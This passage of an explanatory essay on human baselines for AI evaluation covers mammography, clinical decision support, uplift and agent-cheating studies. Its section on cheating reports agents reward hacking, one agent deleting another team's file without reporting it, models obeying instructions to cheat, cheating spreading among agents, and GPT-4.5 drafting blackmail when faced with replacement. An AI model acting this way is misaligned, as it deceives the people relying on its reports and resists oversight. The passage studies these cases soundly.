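The first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

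The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which followed the women for two years or until their next screening. The counts are calculated from the published rates. An interval cancer is one that appears between screenings, after a clear result. These cancers usually have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, so counting them comes closer to measuring harm.

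The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If most of the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the number of interval cancers would have fallen much further. Most of the 76 would therefore have been found at a later screening or not at all. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to unnecessary treatment. The risk of overdiagnosis is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and made up 23 of the 76. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which is reassuring. The next screening rounds will be more informative, because they should find fewer cancers if AI is only detecting them earlier.

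Overdiagnosis also inflates sensitivity, which here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening plus interval cancers. If the AI group had found only 262 cancers and still had 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 76.2%. Nearly two thirds of the improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% comes from the extra detections, and the rest from fewer interval cancers.

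### Non-inferiority and its margin

The researchers did not set out to prove that AI reduces interval cancers. They tested for non-inferiority, which means showing that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They chose a margin of 20%:

ratio = interval cancer rate with AI ÷ interval cancer rate with standard reading

The AI procedure passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates, with AI to without, is below 1.20. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which gives a ratio of 0.88 and an interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The procedure passed narrowly and would have failed with a limit of 1.15. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range for the absolute difference,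 from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI to 0.28 more.

The first row below is the real result, and the other two are invented to show how the test behaves.

| Trial | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Verdict with a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 0.88 | 0.65 to 1.18 | non-inferior, not shown to be better |
| Same ratio, half as many women | 0.88 | 0.58 to 1.34 | inconclusive |
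| AI slightly worse, 20 times as many women | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 | non-inferior, and clearly worse |

As the last row shows, a method can be demonstrably worse than the old one and still pass, because the margin allows some loss in exchange for another benefit. In MASAI the benefit was saving radiologists' time, and Lång and colleagues say they set the margin by weighing interval cancers against reading workload. At the control group's rate, 20% more interval cancers would mean about 19 more women with interval cancers in a group of 53,000. Whether 48,000 fewer readings justify that increase depends on how short of radiologists a country is. A stricter margin also requires a larger trial. If the two methods are really equal, halving the margin to 10% roughly quadruples the number of women needed.

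Margins can also compound. If a hospital replaces double reading with an AI system, then replaces that system twice, and each new system has up to 20% more interval cancers than the one before, the last could have 73% more than double reading even though each passed its test. Researchers can prevent this by comparing each new system with the original double reading, or by using smaller margins in later trials.

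The MASAI result comes from one reading centre, one make of mammography machine, one software version and mostly experienced radiologists. It also depends on double reading being the usual practice. The AI procedure needed about 1.15 readings per woman, so it would slightly increase the workload, rather than reduce it, in a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

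Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a supervised internship. In 2025 it gave half its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic, an assistant called AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes as they wrote them. AI Consult showed green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a possible danger. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but could then overrule it.

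*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians, some of whom had AI. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Visits without AI | Visits with AI | Relative reduction |
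|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These improvements are worthwhile, but the baseline was weak, and about half the visits with AI still had a treatment error. The raters could judge only what clinicians wrote down, and clinicians with AI wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. The raters also agreed only modestly about which visits had errors. Visits with AI took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

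Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. About a week later, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, because patients who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to go elsewhere for help later (7.9% against 12.3%). OpenAI paid for the study, and OpenAI staff took part in the analysis.

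A second study, funded by the Gates Foundation, made patients' health its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which officers had used AI.

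Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the difference because patients in the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI patients and 401 of the others.

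Agweyu and colleagues set no non-inferiority margin in advance, and they warn that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety. Applying MASAI's margin afterwards would not establish that the assistant is non-inferior, even though 8% is below 20%. Researchers who choose the margin and the method after seeing the data can usually find a combination that passes. Here, the result depends on the method, because without the adjustment the ratio is 1.08 with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.4, which would fail.

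The two Penda studies are more consistent than they appear. Doctors found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure within two weeks, so most of those errors had no visible short-term effect. With so few failures, the trial could reliably detect only a very large benefit, such as cutting the failure rate in half. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. On this evidence, the assistant makes care more thorough and does no obvious harm, but its effect on health is unknown.

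Part of the problem is that clinicians often didn't take the software's advice. The physicians on the panel reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72%. In the earlier study, alerts had little effect on treatment errors until Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues. A health service that buys the software without providing similar coaching and feedback should expect a smaller benefit.

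### Members of the public with chatbots

Patients have even more trouble than clinicians using the medical information an AI system can provide. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Oxford, gave 1,298 people written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home.

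Working alone, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively, which was no better than people without a chatbot.

People didn't benefit from what the chatbots knew because they left out important symptoms and, when a chatbot mentioned several possibilities, often settled on the wrong one. Clinical officers at Penda, by contrast, didn't have to think of the right question, because AI Consult read the notes automatically. An earlier version that clinicians had to click to open reached only about 60% of visits.

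The chatbots in the Oxford study are now old, and current ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a higher score on a medical test wouldn't show that, since the older chatbots already scored about 95% alone. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with people. The study also used invented illnesses, and people in real pain may describe it more fully or less clearly.

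### When the alternative is no care

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. For someone who can't reach a clinician, an AI system that is worse than a doctor could still be much better than no care.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with a treatable infection, 300 can see a clinician, who diagnoses 90% of those 300. An AI app diagnoses 70% of the people who use it.

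| Who uses the app | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 270 |
| Only the 700 without a clinician | 760 |
| Everyone, instead of a clinician | 700 |

The app is a large improvement for the 700, but 60 of the other 300 would lose a correct diagnosis if it replaced their clinician. "No care" is the right comparator only for people who would otherwise have had none. An app can leave even these people worse off if it wrongly reassures them and they stop looking for help.

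It is easy to overestimate how many people would get no care without AI. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. For such patients the alternative to AI is poor care, which is a harder baseline to beat than no care.

Many people will also find it unfair to hold AI to a lower standard where patients are poor. The shortage of doctors is partly a result of political choices, and a government that can offer a cheap app instead has less reason to train and pay more of them. The reply is that patients who are ill now can't wait for more doctors to be trained, and withholding a useful tool until it matches a specialist would not get them a specialist any sooner.

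Both points are right, but they apply to different decisions. The absence of care is a good reason to offer a system that falls short of a good doctor, but the system still has to be tested to find out whether it does better than nothing, and it still needs to be improved. The risk of weaker oversight is real, since Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope. An ethics committee and an independent safety board protected patients in the trial, but a clinic that bought a similar tool would not automatically provide either.

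### AI acting without a clinician

A person made every decision in both MASAI and the Penda studies, so the results don't show what would happen if AI worked alone. Research on that question is at an early stage. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that language models are not yet safe for autonomous clinical decision support. It cites two relevant studies from 2026, one of autonomous AI in primary care telemedicine and one of the feasibility of using a conversational diagnostic system in a clinic. A feasibility study mainly tests whether a clinic can run a system at all, so it can help prepare for a randomised trial but can't replace one.

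MASAI's data allow a rough estimate of what would happen if software cleared some breast screening mammograms without a radiologist. Of the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found only six cancers among them. If the software had cleared these women's mammograms alone, radiologists would have avoided about two thirds of their remaining readings. In the worst case, all six cancers would have become interval cancers, raising the interval cancer rate from 1.55 to about 1.70 per 1,000, still slightly below the 1.76 for standard reading. But the confidence interval for the ratio of these two rates would extend up to about 1.29, so a trial of MASAI's size could not have shown that this procedure was non-inferior. Women who report a lump would still need a person to examine them, whatever the software's score.

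### How the baseline moves after adoption

Once clinicians work with AI every day, their performance without it may change, and so does the human baseline. A Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), raised this concern. Doctors at four centres had begun using AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers looked at colonoscopies done without AI before and after this change. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

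The Hospitalist reported that after the centres adopted AI, they randomly assigned each colonoscopy to be done with or without it, so the fall can't be due to doctors saving the AI for difficult patients. But the comparison between the periods before and after adoption was not randomized. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths with or without AI. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

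The fall was largest at centres that had started with high detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even skilled doctors are affected. However, chance would produce the same pattern, since a centre with an unusually good quarter tends to do worse in the next.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

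| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish fall corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just below that range, so a loss of that size looks unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors. But they found no more polyps with AI, which may mean that they never came to rely on it. The less experienced group's result is also hard to interpret, because about 17 months separated the first and last phases, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven doctors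 in that group also did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

If doctors lose skill after adopting AI, whether it counts as an improvement depends on the baseline. Suppose doctors at the Polish centres find adenomas in 25% of colonoscopies with AI. That is higher than their current rate of 22.4% without it, so switching it off tomorrow would be a mistake. But it is lower than the 28.4% they achieved before AI was introduced, so adopting it made care worse. A trial that starts after adoption can measure only the first difference. To measure the second as well, hospitals can record clinicians' performance before introducing AI and regularly test them without it afterwards. Those tests would also show how well clinicians could cope if the software failed.

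The same problem could affect a trial's control group. In MASAI, the same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. If working with AI had made them less careful without it, standard reading would have looked worse than it was and the trial would have exaggerated the AI's advantage. Standard reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women during the trial, the same as the programme's usual rate, so there is little sign that this happened.

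Practice with an AI assistant can also improve clinicians' skill. At Penda, the share of AI-group visits in which the assistant's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Clinicians were apparently learning to avoid the mistakes that set off alerts. One clinician reported that colleagues without the assistant were writing better notes too, an improvement that would make the measured benefit too small. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people see an algorithm's advice repeatedly.

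Some studies use another AI system as the baseline. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested whether a specialised AI agent helps patients prepare for a doctor's appointment better than an ordinary chatbot. All three groups used AI, so the study can't show whether either kind helps more than a list of questions on paper.

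## Human baselines for general-purpose AI

Driving and medicine have licensed practitioners, so evaluators know where to look for a reference group. No single profession covers the work of a general-purpose language model, which may answer a legal question, fix a program and plan a holiday within an hour. Many models also work as agents, carrying out tasks by running code, editing files or using websites. Evaluators therefore usually recruit people for a particular test, and the human baseline depends on who those people are and what they are allowed to do.

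### Recruiting, paying and timing people

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy to answer written biology questions over two months, and another 47 with scientific training and programming experience for longer coding tasks. Most of those who answered the written questions worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. This gave them little reason to cheat, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but also little reason to try hard, and bored participants lower the human baseline.

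Time limits matter as much as pay. The experts in the same study had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. An evaluator comparing the two groups has to know both limits, because a novice with three hours for a question may beat an expert with 20 minutes just by having more time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) set much stricter rules on tools. People could use only pen and paper or a plain text file, and could not use calculators, search the web or even copy and paste. The models had no tools either, so the conditions matched. But the result is weak evidence of how people and models would compare in an office where both had calculators, just as Microsoft's first test of doctors was weak evidence of how doctors would perform with textbooks.

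*Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei et al., 2025) is the most thorough review of these practices. Wei and colleagues examined 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims that a model outperforms people. Their checklist covers a study from design to publication. They recommend that researchers define the population their participants represent, recruit enough participants, give people and models the same questions and comparable instructions, report the uncertainty in both scores, and release the data where possible.

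Reporting uncertainty would rule out many claims of superhuman performance. Suppose ten people average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average person runs from about 59% to 81%, so a model that scores 78% has not clearly beaten the average person.

*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Readers of the other 48 can't tell whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes to look at each picture.

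*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous knowledge, asks AI developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. It asks developers with no human baseline to explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard and found "noticeable differences".

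People and models often answer different questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model's results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions about solving laboratory problems. The developers left out the 172 questions that require images, so the score covers only 107. For a related test on human pathogens, the report warns that each expert answered only a subset of questions suited to that expert. Both choices are reasonable, but in each case the model's score and the experts' score come from different sets of questions.

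### Better on average, but less reliable

An average score can hide the failures that matter most to someone who wants to hand over a task completely. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants with small changes, such as different names or a different layout.

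The researchers asked each model every question six times. From the answers, they calculated the model's accuracy on a single try and its chance of getting all 16 answers right when asked each of a family's four questions four times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of getting all 16 answers right averaged only 86% across families. Small error rates compound over repeated tries, as they do over the steps of a long task.

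The errors would compound much faster if they were random. The third column below shows how often all 16 answers would be right if every try had the same independent chance of success.

| | Single try | All 16 right, if errors were random | All 16 right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
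| People | 90.8% | 21% | not measured |

GPT-6.2 Astra does far better than 70% because it mostly fails the same few questions every time. A company can find such failures by testing and give those tasks to people. An error that appears once in six tries is harder to find. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

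Four people answered each original question once, and none of them saw the variants. People were right 80.3% of the time on the 315 questions that the researchers first considered. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, and some others that turned out to be ambiguous. People scored 90.8% on the 136 that remained, partly because the selection left no question with a human score below 75%.

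The best models therefore beat a typical person on a single try, even on questions chosen because people find them easy. The study can't show whether people are more consistent, because nobody answered a question twice. If people's mistakes were random slips, they would get all 16 answers right in only about 21% of families. If each person either understood a family completely or failed it completely, the figure would be about 91%, a little below GPT-6.2 Astra's. (Both figures assume that the variants are as hard for people as the originals.)

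*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) asked 70 people everyday reasoning questions, then repeated the ones each person had got wrong. The second answers matched the first only moderately well, so some of the errors were probably stable misunderstandings and others were slips. Because the study didn't repeat the questions people had got right, it doesn't show how often they would get those wrong on a second try. Many AI models may be less reliable than people on simple tasks, but *Humanity's First Exam* does not establish this.

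The researchers also chose only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered incorrectly, so the results overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so the selection is less unfair to them than to the models used to pick the questions.

A more useful finding for employers is that people and models fail at different things. People did worst on mathematical and verbal questions and best on pictures. The models did the reverse, averaging 98% on mathematical questions and 83% on pictures, and visual mistakes made up 73% of their wrong answers. An office that replaces a clerk with a model of the same average accuracy will therefore see different mistakes. Its existing checks may miss them, because a supervisor used to rechecking a clerk's sums may not think to check whether the model read the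 right line of a scanned form.

### When matching experts is a warning sign

Expert-level performance by an AI system is good news on most tasks, but a reason for concern when the knowledge could help someone make a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2025 the leading model on the Virology Capabilities Test outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within the virologists' own specialities. Evaluators read that score as a sign that the model might give an amateur help that once required a specialist.

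This reversal changes which mistakes in a baseline are dangerous. Comparing robotaxis with unusually bad drivers can make an unsafe car look safe, whereas comparing a model's knowledge of viruses with that of rushed or unmotivated virologists can make a harmless model look dangerous. In tests of dangerous knowledge, the mistake to worry about is a baseline that is too strong. A developer who compares its model with a team of the world's best virologists working without a time limit could report that the model falls short of experts when it already knows more than nearly all virologists.

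The virology test also measures only knowledge, which is just part of what making a weapon would require. Someone who knows why an experiment failed may still lack the materials, equipment and manual skill to repeat it. A high score is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but it doesn't show that an amateur could make a weapon with the model's help.

### Novices with ordinary tools

Uplift studies directly measure how much AI helps novices by having them attempt a task with or without it. The baseline is novices with ordinary tools, mainly an internet connection. If the comparison group had no tools, the measured benefit of AI would include the benefit of information that novices could have found with a search engine.

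In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, much as chatbots alone outperformed the members of the public who used them for medical advice. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably help more.

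A ratio like 4.16 is hard to interpret without the underlying scores, because going from 2% to 8% and from 20% to 80% are both fourfold gains. Other weaknesses of the study are that only ten people answered the written questions and that everyone knew whether they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. One of the longer tasks also gave novices the scientific paper containing the key method, so the internet group started with help that a real amateur would have had to find.

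Success on a written test also differs from success in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Novices attempted five tasks that together resemble a method for building viruses from genetic material, with either AI or the internet alone. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the whole sequence. On this evidence, the large gains on written tests in 2025 did not carry over fully to practical work, though the result may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

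What counts as "ordinary tools" also changes over time. Zhang and colleagues had to tell the internet group to avoid the AI summaries that Google now shows above its search results, so their baseline represents the internet as it was a few years ago. That is the right comparison for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed the risk. A company deciding whether to release one more model might prefer to compare it with the models that anyone can already use, which would show a smaller effect. But if every company did that, each release could add a little risk and still pass, just as non-inferiority margins can add up over several replacements.

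Anthropic ran its own trials with novices before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and the improvement it saw was one reason it gave that model stricter safeguards. Trials of that period sometimes had only eight to ten participants, which is very few to base such a decision on.

### Do people cheat as often as agents?

An agent can also do harm by cheating at its job. One form of this is reward hacking, in which the agent satisfies whoever or whatever is scoring the work without doing it properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models did this across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case,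 an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

Gray Swan publishes no human rate for these tests, and no study appears to have put people through the same or closely similar scenarios. It is therefore unknown whether 0.8% is better or worse than an office worker's rate would be.

The rates also depend on the scenarios and on what counts as cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and the share of solutions judged to be cheating ranged from 16.3% on one kind of task to 82.5% on another. Agents often read the hidden answers in the task with the lowest rate, but the judges counted this as cheating only if the submitted solution used them. A teacher would probably be stricter with a student who read the answer key.

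Government evaluators define cheating differently. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the scope of the task, and treats its figures as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some cases. For NIST, the US standards agency, the definition of cheating includes solving a task with information the agent was not meant to have. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants could have cheated this way, because they found test questions posted in full online. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers and trusted that they didn't. A fair comparison would require monitoring people as closely as agents.

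The nearest human evidence comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), in which people and AI models received the same written instructions, including some to cheat. In one experiment, they reported ten die rolls, and higher numbers earned more money for the person giving the instructions. In the other, they reported income subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. The people acting as agents came from an online panel and could earn a bonus for following the instructions.

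| Obeyed an instruction to cheat as much as possible | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

These percentages are from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Three other models of the time also obeyed dishonest instructions more often than people did. Explicitly forbidding the dishonest act at the end of the instructions was the most effective way to prevent it, but an employer would have to write a new prohibition for every task.

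This is strong evidence that the older models were more willing than people to cheat on request, but weak evidence about Gray Swan's agents, which are much newer and cheated without being asked. The closest human figure for unprompted cheating comes from another part of the research, in which about 5% of people cheated when reporting their own die rolls for their own profit. But they could gain at most 25 cents, and the rolls appeared on a computer screen, which tends to make people more honest. An employee with a deadline and a job to lose has stronger reasons both to cheat and to be honest.

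Gray Swan could fill this gap fairly easily by hiring experienced office workers and programmers, giving them the same files, instructions and permissions as the agents, and having the same judges score both without knowing which was which. This would also test the scenarios. If one careful employee in ten deleted the other team's file because nothing marked it as important, an agent that did the same would look careless or badly informed, and the scenario would need rewriting. Kelly and colleagues used people this way to remove unclear questions from their exam.

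### Should agents be compared with employees?

The case for comparing agents with employees is that agents usually replace employees. Like agents, employees cut corners, misuse shared files and claim to have tested things they haven't. A company that required an agent never to do any of this would hold it to a standard that none of its staff meets, and might keep a less honest process as a result. Companies also have audits, spending limits and second signatures because people sometimes cheat. Knowing that an agent cheats no more often than staff do would help a company judge whether those controls are enough for the agent.

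One objection to comparing rates per task is that AI agents can complete far more tasks than people, so they can cheat more in total even at a lower rate. Suppose 100 employees each complete 20 tasks a day and cheat on 1% of them, for a total of 20 cases a day. Agents that cheat on 0.8% of tasks but complete 50,000 a day produce 400 cases. The firm gets 25% more tasks done per case of cheating, so the rate per task is still a fair measure of quality. But a compliance team that could investigate 20 cases a day can't investigate 400. Köbis and colleagues similarly argue that delegating more often will increase the total amount of dishonesty, even if machines are no less honest than people.

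The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that cheating could have worse consequences as models improve, even if they cheat no more often, because more capable models may find more damaging methods that are harder to detect.

Employers can fire a dishonest employee and courts can punish one, but neither sanction applies to a model in a comparable way. Lawfare discusses a test in which GPT-4.5 faced replacement, reasoned that it should exploit a man's personal situation, and drafted a blackmail email. It argues that if a person had written that reasoning, "any legal factfinder would call it intent, not error". Someone else has to answer for what a model does, and a firm that measures only cheating rates may not have decided who. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge one advantage of agents, which is that they may leave more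 evidence than people do. A log of every command makes an investigation easier if someone reads it.

Delegating to AI can also change how managers behave. In the die-roll experiments, 95% of people were honest when they reported their own results, but only about 15% were honest when they could delegate the report to AI by setting a dial between accuracy and profit. However, people who wrote instructions in plain language asked AI to cheat about as often as they asked other people. A firm should therefore compare a manager working through an AI agent with a manager working through an employee, because testing the agent alone leaves out the manager's behavior.

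Shared faults are the most serious objection. A thousand agents may be copies of one model and fail together, which engineers call common-cause failure, whereas a thousand employees have different habits and loyalties. Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% then cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

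Vaid's experiments show that a cheating rate measured on agents working alone, as an employee's might be, can greatly underestimate how often they cheat in a team. The experiments had no human group, so they don't show that agents are more easily influenced than people, who also copy their colleagues' dishonesty. An employer could reasonably use staff as the baseline for deciding whether an agent's work on a single task is good enough. But before connecting hundreds of agents to the same accounts, it would need to test them as a group and limit the damage they could do together.

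## Rare and catastrophic failures

A few thousand test tasks can show how often AI agents cheat, but they provide almost no evidence about a disaster that happens once in a million tasks. Road deaths pose the same problem. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each person who dies in a crash, so a robotaxi company can operate for years without a death and still have little evidence that its cars are less deadly than human drivers.

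### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has a probability F of failing in any one mile, and one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of completing n miles without a failure is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−F × n)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, an evaluator needs a clean record so long that a system failing at rate F would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

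n = −ln(0.05) ÷ F ≈ 3 ÷ F

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles:

2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

"Driving to Safety," a 2016 RAND report, calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

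The distance needed to show that the death rate is below 1.09 is shortest when the record has no deaths, and it increases with each death.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

The required mileage also grows as the improvement gets smaller. A fleet that is 20% less deadly than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99, but chance alone could easily move the fleet's total by 10 in either direction. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles, which they call "almost ludicrous".

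Large improvements can be detected after far fewer miles. If a fleet were 80% less deadly than human drivers, about 580 million miles of driving would give a better than 80% chance of showing that it is safer. Koopman has estimated that clear comparisons will be possible at around 2 billion miles, which is about right for a fleet that is half as deadly as human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove a car's safety by test-driving it before release. That is still true of a new system, but large commercial fleets can now cover the necessary distances faster. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 16 months.

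### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, but they had also been in two fatal crashes. In one of them, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit a line of waiting cars that included an empty Waymo.

The other was the motorcyclist's death in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the motorcycle hit the rear left corner of a Waymo car that was slowing for a right turn. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), another driver then struck the fallen rider and fled, and the Waymo was empty.

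A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports that a man was crossing outside a crosswalk when a vehicle hit him and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) adds that the Waymo, again empty, had detected him about 150 feet away and slowed from 24 miles per hour to about 5 before he hit its left rear.

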